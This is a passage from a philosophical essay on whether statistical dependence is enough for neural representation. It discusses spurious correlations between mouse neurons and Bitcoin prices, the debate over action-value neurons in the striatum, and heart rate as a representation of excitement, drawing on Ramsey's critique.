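Shuffling fails because it destroys the autocorrelation that caused the problem. Real prices drift, and shuffling makes them jump about from minute to minute. In the example with 180 points, correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.075 with shuffled prices and 0.33 with unrelated prices that drift. The real price will therefore often correlate with a neuron much more strongly than its shuffled copies do, even when it has nothing to do with the neuron. Zhu and Xie proved that for unrelated random walks, a shuffling test based on distance correlation falsely finds a relationship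 with a probability that approaches 1 as the series get longer. In their simulations, it did so in 94% of pairs with 100 points and in all 300 pairs with 500 points. When they applied it to the independent steps of the same walks, it did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

Shuffling assumes the same spread as the standard test, so we would expect it to flag about as many neurons. Meijer doesn't explain why it flagged 41.5% when the standard test flagged 70.5%. He may have counted only correlations above the shuffled ones, which would leave out the strongly negative ones.

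Meijer then tried two methods from Harris (2020), *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, that keep the order of each series intact. The session permutation method swaps whole sessions to test whether neural activity correlates better with behaviour from the same session than with behaviour from other sessions. Harris requires at least five sessions recorded under the same conditions; five sessions allow 120 pairings. Meijer adapted the method by comparing each neuron with 1,000 stretches of price that began at random times between 2019 and 2020. To pass, a neuron had to correlate better with the original price series than with these stretches, which drifted just as much. Only 5.6% of neurons passed, close to the 5% expected by chance.

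The method assumes that the sessions are independent and that any of them could have been paired with any other. Harris warns that this assumption can fail. If the recordings from an animal get worse over several days while its performance also declines, its neural activity will best match its behaviour from the same day, even if neither affects the other. The method would correctly detect a dependence, but the dependence would reflect a common cause.

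The linear shift method needs only one session. Meijer took the firing rate in the middle 50 minutes of each recording and correlated it with the price over the same period. He then moved the price window earlier and later in one-minute steps. If a neuron really tracked the price, the correlation should be strongest when the two windows coincide. By this test, 4.2% of the neurons still appeared to track the price.

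The method assumes that the shifted series is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not depend on when the recording starts. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proved that under this assumption the method limits false positives however strong the autocorrelation is. Suppose a researcher tries N steps in each direction, giving 2N + 1 positions including the unshifted one. If the series are independent, the probability that the unshifted association is among the top M is at most M/(N + 1). The case M = 1 shows why. Two positions no more than N steps apart cannot both be the strict maximum among all positions within N steps, since each would need a stronger association than the other. Any N + 1 consecutive positions therefore contain at most one such maximum. Stationarity makes every position equally likely to be one, so the probability for the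 unshifted position is at most 1/(N + 1), which is 5% when N = 19.

The method can work on Bitcoin prices even if they behave like a random walk and so are not stationary. It is enough for the changes in price to be stationary, because a linear correlation ignores the overall level of the prices in a window.

Both methods still allow false positives at the 5% level, so Meijer added a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false. After the correction, 0.07% of neurons, or about 28, remained significant under session permutation, and none did under the linear shift.

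The reviewer who objected to the one-minute bins also doubted that the paper taught anything new, since neuroscientists already knew to check correlations with methods such as cross-validation, in which a researcher fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Harris found that cross-validation does not solve the problem, because a chance alignment between two drifting series can extend from one part of a session to another. He simulated neurons and behaviour that were unrelated. When the data were divided into unbroken blocks of time, models still seemed to predict behaviour in 54% of sessions if the behavioural variable switched between two values, and in 92% if it varied continuously. When the data were divided by choosing time points at random, models seemed to predict both kinds of variable in 100% of sessions.

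Meijer could not use the method that Harris considers most reliable, because it requires the experimenter to generate one of the series at random. *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, an article in The Transmitter, gives an example. In one task, the stimulus is more likely to appear on the left for a block of about 100 trials, then on the right for the next block, and the sides keep alternating. If the electrode drifts away from a neuron after the first block, the neuron will seem to fire only when the left is more likely. To check, the experimenter generates many other sequences of blocks by the same random rule and tests whether the neuron's activity fits the real sequence better than these "pseudosessions". *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses this method for the side on which the stimulus appeared. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral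 and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) extends randomization tests to experiments in which the stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier.

Neuroscientists have not settled on one remedy. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales*, a study of monkeys, relies mainly on circular shifting, which moves values pushed off the end of a series to its beginning, and describes the result as valid. Harris found that circular shifting gave many more false positives than linear shifting, because joining the end of a drifting series to its beginning usually creates a jump. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) adds that when stimuli are strongly autocorrelated, a recording shorter than a few minutes does not allow enough widely spaced shifts.

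### Whether the neurons represented the price

Baker and colleagues write that, at Level 1, any neural activity that correlates with a state of the world represents that state. In Meijer's study, more than 28,000 neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin. If a significant correlation were enough for Level 1 representation, these neurons would represent the price of Bitcoin, and the dependence view would be absurd.

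A defender of the view can reply that the neural activity and the price were never statistically dependent. Meijer says the neurons could not have encoded the price, because they had no access to it during the recording. He adds that mice "almost certainly lack the capacity to read and interpret complex financial data". The correlation was in the sample, and the dependence view is about the probabilities behind the sample. McCallum, writing about the same problem in econometrics, describes a spurious finding as an apparent relationship that is absent from the process that generated the data.

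This reply works only if the defender says which probabilities count. Suppose we pick a minute at random from one recording in which the neuron's firing rate and the price both drifted upwards. Learning that the neuron was firing fast in that minute makes it more likely that the price was high, so the two share information relative to the minutes in that recording. Zhu and Xie distinguish this association within one pair of series from dependence between the processes that produced them. They prove that for random walks the association is almost never exactly zero in the long run, even when the processes are independent. If this association were enough for representation, a drifting neuron would represent nearly everything else that drifted during the same recording.

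The defender should therefore define dependence across repetitions of the whole experiment, as Harris does. Let x be the entire history of a neuron's firing in a session and y the entire history of the price. The two are independent if

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y),

that is, if knowing everything the neuron did in a session would not help anyone predict what the price did. By this standard the neurons did not represent Bitcoin. The definition also bears on Sober's example. If the price of bread and the sea level each followed a fixed upward trend with independent fluctuations around it, they would rise together in every repetition, and Harris's formula would still count them as independent, since learning the history of one would not change the probabilities for the other.

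Baker and colleagues do not say whether the probabilities range over moments or over whole histories. They have in mind data from an agent's interactions with the world, and no mouse interacted with the price of Bitcoin. But interaction is a causal notion, and the definition of Level 1 doesn't require it.

So the definition still holds, but it doesn't help the researcher. We know that the neurons were independent of the price because of what we know about mice and markets, not because of any single neuron's correlation. If Meijer had found the same results for running speed, hunger or how much a mouse had learned, they would have looked like evidence of representation, since a mouse's neurons could well depend on these variables. But these variables also change slowly, as *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* points out, so the standard test would be just as likely to give a significant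 result if the neurons were unrelated to them.

Better tests give real evidence of dependence, but they require assumptions about how the data arose, such as stationarity or interchangeable sessions. They can also miss dependence. When Harris added a weak link between simulated neurons and a continuously varying behaviour, the safe version of the linear shift test failed to detect it in 11% of sessions. Any dependence above zero is enough for representation at Level 1, so a neuron that fails the test may still represent the behaviour.

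## Neurons said to represent the value of an action

A correlation between a mouse's neurons and the price of Bitcoin is easy to dismiss because a mouse has no access to the price. It is harder to dismiss a correlation with the reward that an animal expects from an action, since an animal that learns by trial and error might well keep track of this. Many neuroscientists believe that neurons in the striatum do so. The striatum is a structure deep in the brain that helps animals select actions and learn from rewards.

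Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein challenged the evidence for this belief in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018). One objection concerns the slow drift that produced the Bitcoin correlations. The other, which applies even without drift, is that a neuron may really depend on the value of an action, but only because it tracks something else that goes along with value, such as how likely the animal is to choose that action.

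### How researchers look for value neurons

In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as going left or right in a maze, and each action brings a reward with some probability. The experimenter changes the probabilities from one block of trials to the next. Nobody can observe how much reward the animal expects, so researchers estimate it from the animal's past choices and rewards with a learning rule called Q-learning. If the animal takes action i on trial t, its value Qᵢ changes to

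Qᵢ(t+1) = Qᵢ(t) + α[R(t) − Qᵢ(t)],

where R(t) is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 if it didn't. The value of the other action stays the same. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far one outcome moves the estimate. If α is 0.1, an action with a value of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a reward. If the animal then tries it again without success, the value falls to 0.495.

The model also says how the values lead to choices. The probability of taking action 1, which researchers call the policy, depends on the difference between the two values:

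P(action 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[Q₁(t) − Q₂(t)])).

A larger β means the animal favours the better action more strongly. If β is 2.5 and the values of actions 1 and 2 are 0.7 and 0.3, the animal takes action 1 about 73% of the time.

Researchers find the α and β that best fit the animal's choices and use them to calculate both values for every trial. They then fit a regression to each neuron's spike count s(t):

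s(t) = b₀ + b₁Q₁(t) + b₂Q₂(t) + error.

If exactly one of b₁ and b₂ differs significantly from zero, researchers count the neuron as an action-value neuron. If both differ significantly from zero and have opposite signs, the neuron's activity seems to follow the difference between the values, and therefore the policy. If both have the same sign, it seems to follow their sum, called the state value, which indicates how good the situation is overall. Using this method, several prominent studies reported that 10% to 40% of striatal neurons represent action values, depending on the threshold for significance.

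### Unrelated neurons that pass the test

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first tried the method on 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates followed one of the two values. It identified 42% of them and missed the rest mainly because spike counts are noisy. They then tried it on another 20,000 whose firing rates followed a random walk unrelated to the task, and it classed 42% of these as action-value neurons. Just under 10% should have passed by chance, since each neuron gets two tests at the 5% level. As with Bitcoin, the standard test fails because the firing rates and the values both drift, and doubling the number of blocks did not help.

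Real neurons may not follow a random walk, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also paired simulated values with recordings from unrelated experiments. The method classed 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, and 23% of neurons from the auditory cortex of rats. The rats were anaesthetised and hearing tones, so they were very unlikely to be learning which of two actions brought more reward.

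The most direct evidence came from 214 neurons that other researchers had recorded while rats were learning to choose. Most were in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, and the rest were in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from it. By the standard method, 32% of the recordings appeared to represent action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then used session permutation, which compares each neuron's activity with action values from other sessions. Only 3.6% passed this test, and about 2% would have passed by chance.

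A reviewer whose comments appear with *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* objected that session permutation misses about 70% of genuine value neurons. In the simulations, it found only 29% of them, and the standard method found 42%. If the original detections had been genuine, session permutation should therefore have kept well over half of them, but it kept about a ninth. The comparison is rough because the simulations used a looser threshold, but missed genuine neurons probably don't account for most of the drop.

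A different objection in the reviews seems stronger. The researchers who made these recordings had reported little coding of action values in the two regions, and had suggested that coding them was not the regions' main function. Other studies had found more value neurons in the dorsal (upper) striatum, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not reanalyse those studies because the raw data were not public. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown that the striatum contains action values.

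### Value or probability of choice

Their second objection begins from the fact that an animal can learn to choose well without estimating the value of anything. In a learning rule called REINFORCE, a single number W determines the policy:

P(action 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W)).

After each trial, W changes by

α(2R − 1)(a − P(action 1)),

where a is 1 if the animal took action 1 and 0 if it took action 2. A reward makes the animal more likely to repeat what it just did, and a failure makes it less likely. The animal comes to prefer the better action, but at no point does it work out how much reward either action brings.

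Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated animals that learned in this way, with neurons whose firing followed the probability of choosing action 1. They fitted Q-learning to the animals' choices anyway and calculated two values for every trial. In the usual regression, 38% of the neurons correlated significantly with exactly one value and so counted as action-value neurons. Only 14% correlated with both values in opposite directions, as policy neurons should.

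The error comes from treating a failure to detect a correlation as evidence that there is none. Since the policy correlates with the difference between the values, every policy neuron correlates with both values, but noise in its spikes often hides one of the correlations. If a test detects each correlation 30% of the time, independently of the other, it will find both in 9% of policy neurons and only one in 42%. Some studies try to avoid this by adding the animal's choice to the regression, but 36% of the simulated policy neurons were still classified as value neurons. Excluding every neuron that correlated with choice reduced the share to 24%.

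No correction for autocorrelation can remove this error, because the dependence is real. If we repeated the whole experiment many times, as Harris's definition of independence requires, a policy neuron's firing would still carry information about the values in every session.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore looked for a quantity that a value neuron would track and a policy neuron would not. They chose the sum of the two values. The covariance between the sum and the difference is

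Cov(Q₁ + Q₂, Q₁ − Q₂) = Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂),

which is zero if the two values vary equally. In the experiment they propose, a colour tells the animal which of four pairs of reward probabilities applies, and the colours change at random from trial to trial, so that the probabilities do not drift. Once the animal has learned all four pairs, a neuron counts as an action-value neuron only if it correlates with both the sum and the difference of the reward probabilities. In simulations, 32% of genuine value neurons passed, compared with 5% of policy neurons and 0.2% of random-walk neurons.

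This test only rules out alternative explanations that someone has thought of. A neuron's activity could follow aQ₁ + bQ₂ for any weights a and b, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein admit that the choice of which weights count as representing an action value is arbitrary. One of the reviewers also pointed out that animals may compare rewards by their ratio instead of their difference, and then the policy would correlate with the sum as well. The reviewer suggested another test, using an animal that chooses A over B 80% of the time whenever A is worth four times as much. The experimenter would offer it three choices, with A and B worth 8 and 2, 4 and 1, or 4 and 4. A neuron that encodes A's value should respond more strongly to the first choice than to the other two, while a policy neuron should respond equally to the first two and differently to the third. But designing such a test requires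 already knowing how the animal makes its choices.

### Evidence that survives the controls

Shin and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021) by reanalysing their own earlier recordings, from 27 rats in 383 sessions and from three monkeys. The rats went left or right in a maze for water, and the reward probabilities changed about every 40 trials. The rat recordings came from three parts of the striatum, four areas of the frontal cortex and the hippocampus.

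Shin and colleagues first estimated how much drift would inflate the results for neurons like theirs. They simulated neurons that were unrelated to value but had the same trial-to-trial autocorrelation as the real neurons. The standard regression classed just over 10% of these as value neurons, when 5% would be expected by chance. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had found 42% with random walks. The excess disappeared when Shin and colleagues added each neuron's spike counts from the previous three trials to the regression.

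Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had tried a similar correction on random-walk neurons and unrelated recordings, and it had failed. The difference is probably how long the drift lasts. In the 2021 paper's simulations, firing rates have a correlation of 0.8 between successive trials but only about 0.01 between trials twenty apart, whereas drift in a random walk has no such limit. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had warned that the drift that matters occurs over tens of trials, because learning takes about that long, and that a session of a few hundred trials is too short to measure it well.

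Shin and colleagues then applied four tests that compare the real data with surrogate data, which keep the drift but break any link between neurons and values. Session permutation and the pseudosession method replace the values. The pseudosession method generates the new values from a learning model fitted to the same animal. The other two tests replace the neural activity. Fourier phase randomization treats a neuron's spike counts as a sum of waves, keeps the strength of each wave and shifts its timing at random, so the new series drifts as much as the old one but at different times. The fourth test does the same but also preserves the distribution of spike counts. All four had error rates of about 5% on the simulated neurons.

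The pseudosession test and both Fourier tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every rat brain area tested except the dorsolateral striatum. Session permutation tended to find fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum and the hippocampus.

Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation can be too strict for experiments like theirs. The better side switched at the start of every block, and blocks had similar lengths in all sessions. The value of going left therefore rose and fell at similar times in sessions that began with the same better side, and moved in opposite directions in sessions that began with different ones. A neuron that tracked this value would also correlate, positively or negatively, with the values from other sessions, so its correlation with its own session would not stand out. The pseudosession test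 has the same weakness because it copies the block structure. This weakness would make both tests miss genuine value neurons rather than produce false positives, so the neurons that did pass are more convincing.

The results are less clear about what the neurons track. In most areas, neurons that responded to action values also tended to respond to the sum of the two values, their difference, or both. Depending on the area, 0% to 23% of them responded to neither. Another 6% to 25% responded to both, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's test would require. The monkeys' neurons showed a similar mixture, and drift can't explain those results because the values in the monkeys' task varied randomly between trials. Shin and colleagues conclude that most of these areas contain neurons with continuously varying mixtures of value signals, not separate groups for value and policy.

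Whether such a neuron counts as an action-value neuron depends on the definition. In principle, a neuron that responds to any mixture of the two values passes the test based on their sum and difference, unless the two weights are equal or exactly opposite. A stricter definition requires the neuron to respond to one value and not the other, which leaves far fewer candidates.

### Where the dispute stands

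A more recent preprint suggests that researchers disagree partly because they recorded from different parts of the striatum. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) recorded from 5,109 striatal neurons in eight mice. The mice turned a wheel left or right and could earn a burst of stimulation to their dopamine neurons, which signal reward, instead of food. To control for drift, the researchers compared each neuron's fit to the real values with its fit to stretches of values drawn at random from all the sessions. At a significance threshold of 1%, 20.2% of the 4,036 neurons that responded to the task encoded action values. The share was 27.3% in the middle of the caudoputamen, the structure that makes up most of the mouse striatum, and 13.6% in the nucleus accumbens, the source of most of the recordings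 in which Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found almost no encoding of action values.

Drift therefore no longer seems a good reason to doubt that some striatal activity is related to value. Researchers have also become more careful about drift. For example, *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* also covers two parts of the striatum, and its reviewers list its controls for drift and autocorrelation among its strengths.

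The second objection still stands. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues fitted their mice's choices with Q-learning, with REINFORCE and with a third model that learns a policy and a state value but no action values. All three fitted about equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the choices which model was right, and they used the values from Q-learning for convenience. A neuron whose activity tracked only the policy could pass their test, since the policy depends on both values.

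They also found that activity in the caudoputamen carried some information about the value of the action the mouse had not chosen. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had told their reviewers that this was an essential test, because a neuron that represents the value of going left should do so even when the animal goes right. But passing this test does not establish that a neuron represents an action value, because a neuron that tracks the probability of turning the wheel right still carries information about the value of turning left when the mouse turns right. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein have since argued more generally, in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?* (2023), that neurons' responses are not sufficient to determine what they do.

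### If both correlations are real

On the dependence view, a neuron whose firing depends on both policy and value represents both, even if the animal learns by REINFORCE and never calculates a value.

The experiment with four colours shows how far this goes. Its pairs of reward probabilities are 10% and 50%, 90% and 50%, 50% and 90%, and 50% and 10%. Suppose that the four colours are equally common, that the animal has finished learning and that neurons are free of noise. A neuron that follows the value of action 1 and a neuron that follows the policy, which depends only on the difference between the values, then share this much information with each quantity:

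| | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that follows the value of action 1 | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Neuron that follows the policy | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The policy neuron shares no information with the sum of the two values, which is why the proposed test can identify it. But it shares half a bit with each value, so on the dependence view it represents both. On the same view, the value neuron represents the difference between the values. It also represents the value of the other action, even though the two values have a linear correlation of zero, because action 2 must pay off 50% of the time if action 1 pays off 10% or 90% of the time.

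A defender could say that a neuron represents whatever it shares the most information with, but this wouldn't settle whether the value neuron represents value or colour. The colour determines both values, so the neuron shares 1.5 bits with the colour too. The new rule does give the expected answer if we compare only the columns of the table.

A better test is how much information a neuron shares with the value of action 1 once we know the policy. The value neuron shares 1 bit and the policy neuron shares 0. Anyone who accepts the dependence view can make this calculation, but on that view a state can represent something without passing such a test. The result also depends on what we hold fixed. Once we know the colour, the value neuron shares no information with the value of action 1 either.

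Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein considered the suggestion that the question is uninteresting, since every variable correlated with action value implicitly encodes it. They replied that a discovery of action-value neurons is supposed to support the theory that an animal's brain calculates the value of each action and uses the results to choose. An animal that learns only a policy would also have neurons whose activity depends on value. On the dependence view, both kinds of animal represent the values of their actions, so we can't tell from such a representation which kind we are studying.

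## Heart rate as a representation of excitement

The dispute over action values concerns cells in the brain, where most people expect to find representations, but the dependence view also applies to the rest of the body. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with heart rate, which at Level 1 represents how excited or anxious a person is. Unlike a mouse neuron and the price of Bitcoin, heart rate and excitement really do depend on each other, but heart rate also depends on many other things.

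The heart's pacemaker cells would, on their own, make an adult's heart beat about 100 times a minute. Parasympathetic nerves slow the heart, usually to between 60 and 80 beats a minute at rest, while sympathetic nerves speed it up, with help from adrenaline in the blood. When a person is excited, the brain typically reduces parasympathetic activity and increases sympathetic activity. Hard exercise has the same effect, but larger. Standing up moves blood into the legs, and the nervous system compensates for the drop in pressure partly by raising the heart rate by several beats a minute. Drugs can weaken the link between heart rate and excitement. A musician who takes propranolol, which blocks the action of adrenaline on the heart, may be very nervous before a concert without having a racing pulse.

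Suppose a woman is excited on 25% of occasions and exerting herself on 25%, independently of each other, and her heart beats fast exactly when she is excited, exerting herself, or both. Her pulse is then fast on 44% of occasions, and a fast pulse raises the probability that she is excited from 25% to 57%. Her pulse shares 0.38 bits of mutual information with her excitement, but it shares the same amount with her exertion, so on the dependence view it represents both equally.

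An observer who also knows whether she is exerting herself, the rival cause of a fast pulse, learns more about her excitement from her pulse, 0.61 bits on average. This is because her pulse at rest shows for certain whether she is excited. The barometer was different, since its needle gave no further information about the storm once the air pressure was known. While she is running, however, her pulse is always fast and carries no information about excitement. An experimenter who recorded only runners would conclude that heart rate does not represent excitement.

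### How well the pulse separates emotions

In a typical laboratory study, researchers measure volunteers' bodily activity in a neutral state, then show them a film clip or ask them to recall something upsetting, and measure again. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, a review of 134 such studies by Kreibig found that anger fairly consistently raises heart rate by increasing sympathetic and decreasing parasympathetic nervous activity. However, the studies differ in ways that could affect the results, including how long they measured the response, with some using half a second and others five minutes.

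A raised pulse need not be a sign of anger in particular, even if anger usually raises the pulse. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* uses the term "fingerprints hypothesis" for the idea that each emotion has its own diagnostic pattern of bodily activity. In one version, variation within an emotion is noise around a single pattern. In another, the pattern itself can vary but still has a typical form that identifies the emotion. The evidence for either version is weak. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that a meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues could not confirm that emotions such as disgust, sadness and fear produce distinct patterns.

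Some researchers have trained classifiers to recognise emotions from measurements of the brain and body, and have taken their success as evidence that emotions have fingerprints. But *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* notes that these studies usually choose clips or music that separate the emotions as cleanly as possible. A classifier that separates these cases may do much worse with mixed and milder everyday emotions. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* gives somewhat more support for bodily differences, because it found that certain bodily states occurred more often during clips meant to evoke some emotions than others. Its participants were healthy older adults, and they all watched the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself might explain part of the result.

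None of this refutes the claim that heart rate represents excitement. Suppose a man is calm half the time and angry, afraid or delighted a sixth of the time each, and his pulse is fast whenever he is not calm. A fast pulse doesn't show which of the three emotions he feels, but it doubles the probability of each, from one in six to one in three. His pulse therefore shares about 0.19 bits of mutual information with each emotion, and on the dependence view it represents all three.

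The evidence makes heart rate a slightly odd example. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, heart rate correlates mainly with whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, while sweating and pupil size correlate more with how aroused the person is. If so, sweating may carry more information about excitement than heart rate does.

### A shared cause in the nervous system

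When someone hears that she has won a prize, activity in her brain plausibly produces both the feeling of excitement and, through the sympathetic nerves, a faster pulse. The pulse and the feeling would then have a common cause, as the barometer reading and the storm do. If dependence due to a common cause counts as spurious, the condition that Baker and colleagues attach to Level 1 excludes their own example of heart rate and excitement, which they give just before stating the condition. This is another reason to think they meant to exclude only correlations that arise by chance in a sample.

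A defender of the stricter reading could say that "excitement" means the whole state of arousal, including the brain activity that drives the heart. Excitement would then cause the fast pulse, and the example would still hold. But whether heart rate represents excitement would then depend on whether the word refers to a feeling or to what produces it, which we can't settle by measuring statistical dependence.

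A third possibility, which William James argued for in the 1880s, is that the body reacts first and an emotion is our feeling of that reaction. We can't learn from correlations whether he was right. We would need to change the pulse directly and see whether the emotion follows. For a long time nobody could change the pulse alone. Stimulant drugs act on more than the heart, and electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve also slows breathing and relieves anxiety independently of the pulse.

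### Pacing the hearts of mice with light

In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) set the pulse of freely moving mice. They injected the mice with a virus that made heart-muscle cells produce a light-sensitive protein. Each mouse wore a small vest with an LED over its chest, and every flash through the skin triggered a heartbeat. The researchers drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second in every two seconds. Control mice wore the vest and received the light but lacked the protein.

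The effect depended on whether the surroundings were risky. In one test, pacing began whenever a mouse entered one of a chamber's two sides. In another, the mice explored a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones. In a third, they could cross an open arena or keep to its edges, as anxious mice tend to. In the last, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water, first with no shocks and then with a 10% chance of a mild one.

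| Test | Paced mice | Controls | Paced mice compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber with pacing on one side | 16 | 16 | No difference in preference (P = 0.67) |
| Raised maze | 16 | 16 | Less time in the exposed arms (P = 0.008) |
| Open arena | 9 | 5 | Less time in the centre (P = 0.018) |
| Lever without shocks | 8 | 8 | No difference in pressing (P > 0.99) |
| Lever with shocks | 8 | 8 | Slower pressing (P = 0.001) |

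So the mice did not seem to dislike the pacing itself. When there was a risk of shock, three of the eight paced mice stopped before completing their 50 presses, while the control mice cut back only when the risk rose to 30%. Pacing at 660 beats a minute, which is within a mouse's normal range, had no effect in the maze or the arena.

Pacing increased activity in several brain regions, including the posterior insula, which receives signals from inside the body. When the researchers silenced the posterior insula in six paced mice, all six completed the lever task despite the shocks, though they pressed more slowly than they had without shocks. Only one of six paced mice whose insula remained active completed the task. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex did not help, and silencing the insula in mice without pacing did not make them bolder. The insula therefore seems to matter for the effect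 of the heartbeat, and not just for caution in general.

The evidence is limited by the small size of the groups. The experimenters also knew which mice carried the protein, although software without this information tracked movement in the maze. The result from the open arena is the least secure. Hsueh and colleagues give P = 0.024 for the difference in how the two groups changed over time, but the accompanying statistic (F = 1.531, with 2 and 24 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a P value of about 0.24, so one of the figures must be wrong. Because the method can only speed the heart up, they could not test whether slowing a frightened mouse's heart would calm it. Pacing also starts each beat in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, which makes it more like a brief arrhythmia than the fast pulse of an excited animal. It may lower blood pressure too, although Hsueh and colleagues think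 this is unlikely to explain the results, since drugs that lower blood pressure tend to reduce anxiety or leave it unchanged. Finally, the experiment measured how cautious the mice were, which may not match what they felt.

Speeding up a mouse's heart can make the animal more cautious, whereas pushing down a barometer's needle does not bring on a storm. At least in mice, then, the dependence between pulse and anxiety probably isn't due only to a common cause. The results support James only in part, because a fast heartbeat alone did not make the mice anxious in safe places. They also complicate the claim that the pulse represents anxiety, since the pulse partly produces that anxiety.

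### Excitement as a representation of heart rate

The dependence view has no difficulty with influence in both directions, because the pulse and excitement carry equal information about each other, as smoke and fire do. This is easiest to see if we write mutual information as

I(R;X) = Σ p(r,x) log₂ [p(r,x) / (p(r) p(x))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Exchanging r and x changes nothing in this formula. For the woman whose heart speeds up with excitement or exertion, knowing her pulse reduces the uncertainty about her excitement from 0.81 bits to 0.43. Knowing whether she is excited reduces the uncertainty about her pulse from 0.99 bits to 0.61. Both reductions are 0.38 bits.

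Her pulse removes 47% of the uncertainty about her excitement, while her excitement removes only 38% of the uncertainty about her pulse. The percentages differ only because her pulse is harder to predict to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that her pulse represents her excitement and not the other way round. If she were excited half the time and never exerted herself, the percentages would be equal, and it would be strange if that made each represent the other.

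If her pulse represents her excitement, then the brain state that makes her excited also represents her pulse. On this view, causes inside the body represent their effects. An infection in the lungs represents the fever it will cause, and a signal from the brain to the heart represents the beats that follow. Baker and colleagues add that green leaves represent the past presence of sunlight. A leaf's colour depends on light, since a seedling grown in the dark stays pale.

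### Ramsey's firing pin

If even a leaf's colour is a representation, the word may no longer explain anything. The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that much talk of representation in cognitive science is empty for this reason. His 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* begins with a chapter called *Demands on a representational theory*, in which he imagines a biologist who claims that some organ contains a pump. When asked how it works as a pump, the biologist answers that it absorbs a chemical, which is what a sponge does. Similarly, someone who calls an internal state a representation should be able to explain how it functions as one. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge. To meet it, a theory must show how being about something is relevant to what the state does.

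A later chapter by Ramsey (2007), *The receptor notion and its problems*, applies the challenge to states that researchers call representations because they respond reliably to some condition. Sprevak's (2011) *Review of Representation Reconsidered* explains that such responses are everywhere. Lightning reliably causes thunder, for example, but few people would say that thunder represents lightning. Dretske had proposed a stricter account in 1988, on which a state must also have become part of a system because it depends on the condition. Ramsey replies that the firing pin of a gun meets both requirements but doesn't represent the trigger. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and gunsmiths put it there because it does. We can explain why the gun fires by describing what pushes what, and saying that the pin is about the trigger would add nothing to the explanation.

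Tonneau (2011), in *Metaphor and Truth*, lists more of Ramsey's examples. A climber's blood changes with altitude but does not represent it. If Ramsey plants a tree for its shade, the length of its shadow depends on the position of the sun, and he plants the tree because of that dependence. The shadow still doesn't represent the sun's position, because he uses it only to keep cool.

Heart rate, like the firing pin, does not seem to be a representation. When an excited person's heart speeds up, more blood reaches the muscles, and we can explain this by describing nerves, valves and pressure, without saying that heart rate represents excitement. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, makes a similar point about adrenaline. Ruth Millikan had suggested that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for strenuous activity, since its function is to prepare the body for them.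 Morgan answers that preparing the body no more involves representation than filtering blood does, and we would learn nothing about kidneys from being told that they use representations to filter blood.

Ramsey's argument is effective against anyone who uses the dependence view to explain behaviour. If every internal state that responds to something is a representation, then saying that an animal uses representations to find food rules out almost nothing. Ramsey points out that even a purely mechanical theory of the mind would count as representational. But Baker and colleagues intend Level 1 for other kinds of research, which seem to include studies of whether the pulse or the skin carries more information about arousal. Researchers doing such a study need to measure dependence, and they can do so without attributing thought to the heart.

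Ramsey also answers this defence. Suppose a doctor announces a representational theory of disease, but by "representations" she means viruses and bacteria. Her theory may explain a great deal, but the word "representation" adds nothing to it. Worse, the word leads people to expect, for example, that the state could be false. Someone who hears that heart rate represents anxiety may assume that a fast pulse in a calm person is a mistake, but mutual information gives no reason to believe this. In studies of the pulse, "carries information about" could replace "represents" without loss and would mislead fewer people.

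The objection that the dependence view doesn't distinguish things with minds from things without them is less convincing. Ramsey himself prefers a stricter concept, on which representations work as internal models whose structure matches that of the thing they stand for. Morgan argues that plants contain such models too. If he is right, Ramsey's concept doesn't distinguish things with minds either. A concept of representation might still be useful in biology or engineering even if it doesn't make this distinction.

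### Who uses the information

Ramsey borrows from Charles Peirce the idea that a representation needs a user. Driftwood that happens to lie in the shape of a map represents nothing on an empty beach, but it becomes a map if someone uses it to find a lake. A compass likewise represents north because a traveller uses its needle to tell direction.

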